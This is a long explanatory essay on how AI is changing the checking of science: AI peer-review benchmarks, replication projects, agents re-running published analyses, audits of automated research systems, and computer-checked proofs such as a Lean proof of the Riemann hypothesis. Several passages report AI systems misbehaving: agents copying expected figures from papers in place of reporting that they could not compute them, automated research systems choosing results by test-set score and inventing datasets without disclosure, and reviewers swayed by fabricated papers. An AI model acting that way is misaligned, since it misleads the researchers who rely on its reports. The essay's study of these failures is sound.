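Jayaram and colleagues at Google tested a newer system, the company's Paper Assistant Tool, on the part of SPOT that covers faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. This part contains 29 errors in 26 papers. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, found 16. Part of the improvement over the 2025 results comes from the grading, because the original graders required a report to match the known error closely in wording, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description.

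The tool gets better results from the model than a single request does by dividing the work. One program splits the paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computing time. Others then examine each section in depth, with access to the rest of the paper. A final program merges their reports and searches the web to remove references to papers or theorems that don't exist. In one paper about a class of mathematical spaces, the model accepted a false statement when given a single request, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

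Twenty-nine errors is a small sample, and the developers were testing their own product. The errors were also already public, so the model's training data could have included some of the corrections.

A second benchmark avoids that last problem because its errors are new. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first attempt was useless because the models found nearly every error, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting something whose absence a careful reader would notice, such as the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing service, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

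| Reviewer | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer (Godlee and colleagues) | 8 planted in one medical paper | 25% |
| One human reviewer (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 major ones planted in each of three medical papers | 29–33% |
| Best single AI system (Litvak) | 100 planted in ten psychology papers | 71% |
| All AI systems together (Litvak) | The same 100 | 93% |
| Google's tool (Jayaram and colleagues) | 29 real ones in mathematics and computer science | 90% |

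The human and AI figures come from different papers with different errors, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is harder to dismiss. Litvak made his errors subtler because AI found the obvious ones, and he cites a separate study in which the best AI system caught 72% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

The table doesn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and roughly seven of those 51 identified planted errors. Some of the others were presumably right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked. If a person needed two minutes to assess each comment, one paper would take about 100 minutes, nearly as long as *BMJ* reviewers spent on a whole review. An AI reviewer that finds more errors may therefore not save a journal any time.

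Google addressed this by giving the reports to authors before they submitted. Authors can often tell quickly whether a criticism is mistaken, and they have good reason to fix real errors before a reviewer sees them. The tool examined more than 4,700 papers across STOC and ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful. At ICML, 35% said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, as did 12% at STOC. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, yet only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML judged the feedback to be mostly or entirely grounded in fact. False alarms were therefore common, but authors tolerated them because the real errors were worth finding.

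### Are AI reviews as good as human ones?

Some researchers have compared whole reviews, rather than only the errors they identify. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. A specialist in the subject judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

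GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, showed no statistically significant difference from the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review.

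The design probably favoured the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged about four. The human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and the criticisms of a reviewer who lists everything, including typos, will score lower on average than those of one who picks the four best points. The AI format also called for quotations as evidence. On the other hand, the best human reviewer of each paper is a demanding standard, and most papers don't get three reviewers of that quality.

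King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, also set a high standard, using 134 reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve their work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts twice, once with only the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a purpose-built prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

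The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often.

Because an AI judge may favor AI writing, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the result, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and had former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews. The study's bigger limitation is that it did not test whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers.

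The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human in Kim and colleagues' study, but far fewer than the humans in King and Worthington's. King and Worthington used a newer model, which may explain much of the difference. But Kim and colleagues relied on specialists to decide what was correct, and some of the AI errors they found came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, which an AI judge might miss for the same reason. Smaller studies that King and Worthington cite also had mixed results. On 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

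The largest real use of AI peer review so far was at the AAAI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got at least two human reviews and one from a system built on GPT-5, which the organisers labelled as AI. The system produced all its reviews in less than a day. At two hours per review, people would have needed about 46,000 hours. In a survey that Verma summarises, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions, but complained that they overemphasised minor issues. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their assessment of a paper, and more than half said it had not. These results are opinions, and nobody planted errors in the papers to test whether human or AI reviewers would find them.

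These findings seem to conflict with the poor AI reviews at *Organization Science*, probably because the reviews were produced differently. King and Worthington ran one of the strongest available models at its highest setting on the full manuscript, whereas a busy reviewer may paste a paper into a chatbot and send the editor whatever comes back.

### Judging whether a paper matters

Researchers can check whether an AI reviewer finds errors they planted, but they have no answer key for a paper's importance, so they usually compare the AI's verdict with a human one. In Verma's own study, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of them accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

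The models' leniency is easy to correct. Nobody had told them how selective to be, and an editor who wants a quarter of the papers can take the quarter with the highest scores. This works only if the right papers get the highest scores.

The evidence here is thinner and mostly concerns older models. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AI reviewers focused on technical validity and overlooked novelty more than human experts did. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human panels were more likely to choose the proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was not.

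Human judgment is an unreliable standard for AI reviewers. In both NeurIPS experiments with two panels, one panel rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Human evaluators have also given highly novel proposals lower scores, according to another study that Liu and colleagues cite. Nobody has shown that AI judges importance well, but the evidence that people do is also weak. Later citations could test both, although they take years to accumulate and measure popularity as much as importance.

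Suppose AI takes over checking papers for errors and people still judge their importance. If that cut a person's work on each paper from two hours to 30 minutes, the same reviewers could handle four times as many papers. Submissions growing by 20% a year would exceed that capacity in about seven and a half years. If they grew by 63% a year, the rate Jayaram and colleagues estimate for the machine-learning conferences in 2026, they would exceed it in less than three.

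### Papers written for a machine reviewer

Authors already have reason to write with an AI reader in mind. Jayaram and colleagues report that Pangram, which makes an AI detector, found that 21% of the reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules.

Some AI reviewers are unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some reviews raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. In another experiment they describe, researchers changed a paper's AI review scores by rewording it without changing its content.

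Treating any serious doubt as a reason to stop and ask a person, whatever the score, would partly remedy the first of these failures. The second is a reason to ask AI reviewers for specific errors instead of scores. An author who revises a paper until the AI reviewer can find no more mistakes may have removed real ones.

But it is easier to avoid a criticism by deleting the passage that prompted it. Litvak's results suggest that this would often work, because his systems failed to notice missing information. In one paper he removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data. Without this information, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission. Journals could require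 such statements on a form, where a blank field would reveal the gap.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to ask whether such habits would correct themselves. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick signs of quality. Suppose exploratory work benefits an author by 2 units more than the alternative when every review is careful, and by 3 units less when every review is superficial. If the difference changes at a constant rate in between, the two kinds of work benefit authors equally when 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers also have a point at which their two options are equally good, because careful reading becomes more of a burden as the number of papers designed for acceptance grows.

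Exploration and careful review reinforce each other when both groups are below their break-even points. When both are above, the bad habits reinforce each other instead, and anyone who reforms alone is worse off. A temporary programme of careful audits could then have a permanent effect if it moved the community back across the boundary. Overload also drives Bergstrom and Gross's loop, but there it harms review by making it more random, whereas in this model it makes reviews predictable in a way that authors can exploit. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which side of the boundary any real field is on.

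AI authors and AI reviewers may also share blind spots, even when no one tries to exploit them. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. They warn that a panel of AI reviewers would offer a narrower range of views. The limit of five criticisms probably explains some of the difference, because reviewers who can make only a few points tend to choose the same obvious ones.

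Litvak reads his results more optimistically, because combining systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. But the systems' misses were far from independent. GPT-5.5 missed 29 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 58. If those misses had been unrelated, all three models would have missed about seven of the same errors. Yet all seven general-purpose models he tried missed the same nine. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so a second review helps mainly when it comes from a different model.

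None of these tests used errors that an AI author had made by accident, where shared blind spots would do the most harm. Liu and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, an audit of two automated research systems. The systems' faults included picking favourable benchmarks and choosing among results after the fact, and these faults were often not visible in the finished papers. An auditor who saw only the manuscript was right 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82% when the auditor also had the code and the records of what the system had done.

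Journals could ask for those records, and AI reviewers could read them where a human reviewer with two hours would not have time. But the records also come from the authors. They can show that an analysis fits the data, but not that another laboratory would get the same data.

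## Replication and the time that experiments take

The only way to find out whether another laboratory would get the same data is for it to repeat the experiment. Researchers call this replication, but many also use the word for re-running a published analysis on a computer. A re-run can take ten minutes, while repeating an experiment can take years.

### What each kind of replication can show

Suppose the ten-year trial of the heart pill has finished, and its authors report that the pill works. A statistician can re-run their code on their data to check whether it produces the published numbers. If she writes her own code from the paper's description, she also learns whether the description was complete. She can then analyse the data in other reasonable ways, for instance by changing how she accounts for patients who dropped out, to see whether the result depends on a choice the authors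 made.

All of these checks use data from the same patients. If chance put healthier people in the group that took the pill, every new analysis may repeat the error. A trial with new patients could expose it, but would take another ten years.

Two trials can also agree and both be wrong. If the pill has a side effect that tells doctors who is taking it, they may care for those patients differently in both trials. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, warn that a shared design flaw can invalidate an experiment and every repeat of it. Testing the same idea by another method gives better protection. Geneticists could ask whether people born with a gene variant that acts like the pill have fewer heart attacks. Doctors don't usually know who carries the variant, so this knowledge would rarely affect the care they give. But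 if the genetic study disagreed with the trials, researchers would not know which was wrong, because carrying a variant for life differs from taking a pill for ten years.

A failed repeat can be just as hard to interpret. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed its participants President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result differed, the two teams could reasonably disagree about whether they had tested the same claim.

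### How many findings the large projects tested

In the early 2010s, 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies for the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. According to The New York Times (2026), they matched the original results 39% of the time. That figure is based on the teams' own judgement, while the 36% given earlier is the share of replications with statistically significant results.

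The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology began in 2013 with a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. By 2020 its laboratories had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at about $53,000 per experiment, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

The largest effort is SCORE, which the US military's research agency DARPA funded. Between 2019 and 2026, its 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports SCORE's results for several kinds of check.

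| Project | What the researchers did | Completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | New data | 100 studies | 39% matched |
| Cancer Biology | New data | 50 experiments | 46% of effects passed most of the statistical tests |
| SCORE | New data | 164 papers | 49% replicated |
| SCORE | Same data, other reasonable analyses | 100 papers | 74% of analyses led to the same conclusion |
| SCORE | Same data, same analysis | 143 papers | 74% matched at least approximately, 54% precisely |

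The 49% depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues' main criterion was whether the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but the 13 measures they tried gave rates from 29% to 75%. They also tested only positive findings, whose effects tend to be smaller when the experiment is repeated because luck inflated some of the original results.

The typical correlation shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in Tyner and colleagues' replications. By the standard formula, a study needs about 120 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 780 for one of 0.10. Checking a claim can therefore take several times as much data as making it did. The median sample was 545 in the replications, compared with 206 in the originals.

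SCORE's teams started replicating 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, or about 23 a year over the programme's seven years. If the studies themselves took only three years, the rate was about 55 a year.

Fifteen of the 164 papers were in political science. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) count 3,464 quantitative papers in that field's three leading journals from 2010 to 2025, or about 217 a year. SCORE tested about two political science papers a year, 1% of what those three journals published. Even if all its replicators had worked on political science, keeping up with the three journals would have required between four and nine programmes of SCORE's size.

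The cost of such an expansion is hard to estimate. The Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) announced a three-year agreement potentially worth more than $7.6 million, but the centre also coordinated the sampling of claims and the re-runs.

A field doesn't have to repeat every study, though. Errington and colleagues argue that only a small part of the literature has much influence on later research, so a modest number of well-chosen replications could do a lot of good. People are also fairly good at predicting which findings will replicate. Two groups of forecasters in SCORE were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, compared with about half the time for guessing. None of the three automated methods SCORE tried was consistently effective.

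### Where the four years went

The cancer replications took 197 weeks on average, nearly four years. Errington and colleagues break this down by stage.

| Stage | Mean length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the experiment and consulting the original authors | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing to start | 12 |
| Laboratory work | 90 |
| Analysis and writing | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

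If AI eliminated all the time spent outside the laboratory, the average replication would take 90 weeks instead of 197, making it a little over twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Blekhman uses this law in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* to argue that AI will save very little time. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. AI could save a larger share of the time in the cancer project, where stages outside the laboratory took more than half the total.

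Problems other than slow cell growth also delay laboratory work. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, 51 needed changes to the agreed procedure, and the researchers made all the changes in only 21. One team needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to switch on an added gene before it could put them into mice. It tried new cells and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80% and gave up, so nobody tested the original claim. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists four papers for which laboratory work began but stopped without any experimental result.

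Poor records caused much of the trouble. None of the 193 experiments came with enough detail for others to repeat it without asking the authors, and for 32% of experiments the authors did not reply or gave no help. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replicators remade the DNA themselves. AI could draft that agreement in a minute and help laboratories keep better records from now on, but it can't recover details that nobody wrote down, such as how many cells a student injected into a mouse in 2010.

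### AI can re-run analyses quickly

Re-running a published analysis involves no cells or mice, and AI has already changed what researchers can do here. Xu and Yang built a system in which Claude directs ordinary programs that download a paper's files, run the code and compare every regression coefficient with the published one. They tried it on 384 political science papers, and the median paper with usable files took less than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, one computer could work through all 3,464 papers in about 24 days, although some take up to an hour and many have no usable files.

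Missing files were the main obstacle. For 109 of the 384 papers, the authors had posted no data or code, and for another 24 the data were restricted. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94%. Across all papers, the estimated reproduction rate rose from 30% before the journals adopted their data-sharing policies to 80% afterwards. These checks therefore depended at least as much on the journals' rules as on AI.

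AI agents can also do more of the work without a purpose-built system. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code reproduced 93% of the individual results, and every tested result in 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62% and 36%. The researchers chose results they had already reproduced three times by hand, so these figures measure the agents' skill, not the quality of the literature.

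The benchmark also included ten results that no one could reproduce because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as irreproducible when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. An agent that has seen the published results is not an independent check, so anyone who uses one for verification should withhold those results.

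In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce the results of 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in, but not the original code or results. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85–91% of the time, and the best agent's estimates fell within the original margin of error more than 80% of the time. An AI system traced the discrepancies and attributed most of them to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers.

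AI coding agents could supply many independent analyses of the same data, provided they don't all make the same choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research? (2026)* compares two agents with human teams who had analysed the same question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the range of the human teams' estimates. But on an outcome that combined several survey items, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, so using a second agent would have added little for that outcome.

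### A successful re-run can repeat a mistake

If a paper's code merges two data sets incorrectly, rerunning it repeats the mistake and produces the published number. Someone has to read the code to find the error, and it is less clear how much AI helps with that.

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of social science papers, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps with these checks. The trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with one paper. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass everything to ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves.

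| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 |
| People with ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT with minimal supervision | 37% | 0.23 |

The 37% is out of date because the trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Even in July 2025, *REPRO-Bench (2025)* found that the best existing agent scored only 21% at rating papers' reproducibility on a four-point scale, which is worse than guessing. The agents in the 2026 studies are far better at running analyses, but those studies did not test whether they could find mistakes in the authors' code.

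The difference between the first two rows may last longer. People using ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as people without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have read the code less closely because they had an assistant. A stronger assistant would find more errors itself, but it could also give people more reason not to check for errors themselves.

Fast re-runs also can't show which findings would survive a new experiment. SCORE's summary reports that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A journal that re-ran every analysis it published would catch many mistakes with little effort, but it would still need new data to learn which effects were real.

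### Audits of research that AI systems produce

When an AI system does the whole study, an auditor has to examine how it chose what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) carried out the audit of two automated research systems that Liu and colleagues describe. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers in training, and followed each system's decisions.

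Both systems ran several experiments and used an internal score to decide which to write up. The score depended partly on performance on the test data, which researchers normally set aside until the end to get an unbiased measurement. The systems therefore favoured versions that had done well on the test, even when their other results were weak. If twenty worthless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and a paper that describes only that one will look sound.

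The systems also sometimes invented a data set, or used only part of the one they were given, and didn't disclose this in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures of success. Access to the code and logs raised the accuracy of their AI auditor from 51% to 74%, a somewhat smaller gain than Liu and colleagues report. Repeating the reported experiment on new data would also expose a lucky result, but reading the logs takes far less time.

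Audits like this matter more than estimates of speed. Kosmos, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, supposedly does six months of research in a day. Blekhman points out that this figure comes from early users' estimates. Users can judge how long the work would have taken them without knowing whether the results are right.

### Faster laboratories

Laboratory automation is older than today's AI agents. Luo and colleagues cite a "Robot Scientist" that, by 2009, could identify the functions of yeast genes by itself. Yeast suits automated experiments because it can double in about two hours and needs little more than warmth and sugar.

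More recent systems often still depend on people to do the lab work. FutureHouse's Robin proposed a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and human researchers ran the experiments. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, the researchers replaced the cells Robin had suggested with a kind that was quicker to obtain.

A San Francisco start-up called Capable says it can now go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, and it is hiring engineers to add robotic arms. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. That seems right, but it also means other laboratories could remove many of the same delays.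 Elsewhere, a grant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and ethics approvals and data agreements can take many months more, but people set these timetables and can change them.

A 24-hour experiment can only measure what happens within 24 hours. It can show whether a drug reaches a tumour or kills cells in a dish, but not whether the drug helps a mouse live longer.

### What more intelligence does not shorten

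Some experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Breeders need many months to produce mice with the right combination of genes, and in some diseases the mice show nothing useful until they are old. If a person's memory will fail in eight years, even a better scientist has to wait eight years to observe it.

How long a clinical trial takes also depends on how many suitable patients exist. If 200 people a year develop a rare disease and half of them agree to take part, a trial that needs 500 patients takes five years to fill. AI could find eligible people that clinics overlook, or design a trial that needs fewer patients, but once every willing patient has joined, researchers must wait for more people to fall ill.

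Rare side effects set another minimum. If a harm does not occur in any of *n* patients, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n*. To rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients with no cases. A rich health system could recruit that many in a year, which would be long enough to detect an allergic reaction. But a one-year study would miss a cancer that takes ten years to appear, even with a million patients.

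### Can simulation or better measurement replace the wait?

Even a very good AI system would need a tested model of the human body before it could replace a slow experiment with a simulated patient. Engineers can rely on simulated airflow to test wing designs because they know the equations and have compared the results with real wings many times. Nobody has comparable equations for human ageing, so anyone simulating a trial of a drug against ageing has to assume how the drug affects the body, which is largely what the real trial is meant to find out. Repeating the simulation gives a more precise estimate of what follows from that assumption, but does not test it.

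Better measurement is more likely to shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the square of the random variation in its measurements, so halving that variation cuts the number to a quarter. This could save years when recruiting patients is the slowest step. A precise scan might also reveal damage long before a patient has symptoms, so the trial could end sooner.

The quick measurement can replace the slow one only if changes in it reliably predict what happens to patients. Researchers usually learn whether this is true from earlier slow trials of similar treatments. If the heart pill lowered cholesterol in the same way as drugs already known to prevent heart attacks, a fall in cholesterol after six months would be good evidence that the pill prevents them too. The same fall would be much weaker evidence if the pill worked in a new way.

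Research on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, shows how badly quick mouse experiments can fail as a stand-in for human trials. Errington and colleagues describe how an institute retested more than 100 potential drugs that had reportedly slowed the disease in mice and found that none worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials that involved thousands of people and cost millions of dollars. Repeating the mouse experiments first could have spared many of those patients a useless treatment.

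Researchers can also avoid the wait by using data that others have already collected. For 66 of the 164 papers in SCORE's replications, the teams used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. These papers replicated about as often as those for which teams collected new data (51% compared with 48%). A health survey that began in 1990 already covers decades of ageing and many rare illnesses, and an AI agent could test a new idea against it in an afternoon. This works for questions about diet, income or old medicines, but not for questions about a drug that nobody has taken yet.

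## Proofs checked by computer

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require experiments or clinical trials, but it has been slow because few people are able and willing to read a long proof closely enough to catch a mistake. A computer can now check the proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. People still have to do some reading, but the amount no longer depends on the proof's length.

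### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs in a formal language. Isabelle, which Ramos and colleagues used for the Jacobian counterexample, is another. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces Lean with one of the shortest theorems possible. With a proof filled in, it reads:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The theorem is named `two_eq_two`. Its statement, 2 = 2, comes after the colon, and its proof comes after `by`. The proof is a single command, `rfl`, which works when the two sides are the same. If the statement were 2 = 3, the command would fail. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will process the file but warn that the proof is missing.

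Longer proofs use commands that search for many logical steps at once, and an AI system such as Claude may choose the commands. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier theorems. The kernel rejects the proof if a mistaken command makes it invalid, so neither the commands nor the AI system has to be reliable for people to trust a proof that passes.

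Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, one of which is the axiom of choice. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by declaring it a fourth axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells readers to run a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list includes an extra axiom or the trace left by `sorry`, the proof is incomplete.

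### Checking 17 million lines in a day

When Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he released only Lean source code, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. There was no paper to referee, because Alpöge had yet to write up the argument, which he called "incredibly long". The code filled 175,187 files. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to read all 17 million lines.

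Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had listed four questions to ask about any such code, especially if AI wrote it. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, used these questions as their criteria.

They first asked whether the formal statement was right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined that statement long before anyone had a proof.

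The second question was whether the code compiled, meaning that Lean could process all of it without errors. Compiling can require a very large computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that the code for the Riemann proof compiled.

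Third, they had to make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not one that only looked like it. Lean lets authors redefine familiar symbols, so a line that looks like a famous theorem can mean something else. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge's code proves.

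Finally, the volunteers tested whether the proof was valid. They exported it to a file that contained no runnable code, so that nothing hidden in the source could interfere with the check. They then checked this file with several kernels that different people had written in different programming languages.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for 20 November:

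| Check | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 |
| Run every file through Lean's own kernel again | About 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda, an independent kernel | 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche, another kernel | 21:19, after 3 minutes |
| Compare the theorems with the separate statement file | 21:19 |
| Check every compiled file with lean4lean, a third outside kernel | About 21:55 |

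The proof passed every check in the table and used only the three standard axioms. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used in it. Lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. In both cases the checker had failed to reach a verdict, not found an error. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file when Sutherland last updated the log that day, at 22:05.

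It had accepted the file by 13:55 the next day, about 21 hours after Sutherland's copy finished compiling. At that time, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo completed a separate set of checks on 21 November, listed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026). He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the company's AI helped to test its own proof. This would be a serious weakness if readers had only an AI's report, but the kernels produced the verdicts, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks.

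On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, which took five hours, and all six accepted it.

### What people still had to read

As with Connes's conjecture, a person still had to judge whether the formal version was a *faithful statement*, one that matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem it is named after. For all five theorems in Alpöge's release, that meant reading about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*.

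The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. In words, Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The clause that excludes the negative even numbers looks like this:

`¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`

One clause in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis requires that no natural number *n* makes *s* equal to −2(*n* + 1). If someone typed ℂ, the complex numbers, instead of ℕ, *n* could be any complex number, and *n* = −*s*/2 − 1 would always satisfy the equation. The clause would then exclude every *s*, so the theorem would no longer be about any zeros. A student could prove this theorem, still named RiemannHypothesis, in a few lines, and every kernel would accept the proof.

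A mistake in the other direction is easier to catch. If someone deleted the clause, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½, so no valid proof of it could exist. A proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is not too strong, but it can't show that the statement is strong enough.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a statement weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The statement replaces the required equality with a subtraction that has to give zero. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every larger even number. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, which is valid even though the statement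 doesn't mean what it is advertised to mean.

Experts can also make mistakes when stating theorems in Lean. When the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it did not exclude *s* = 1, where ζ has no value. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns one there. Two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

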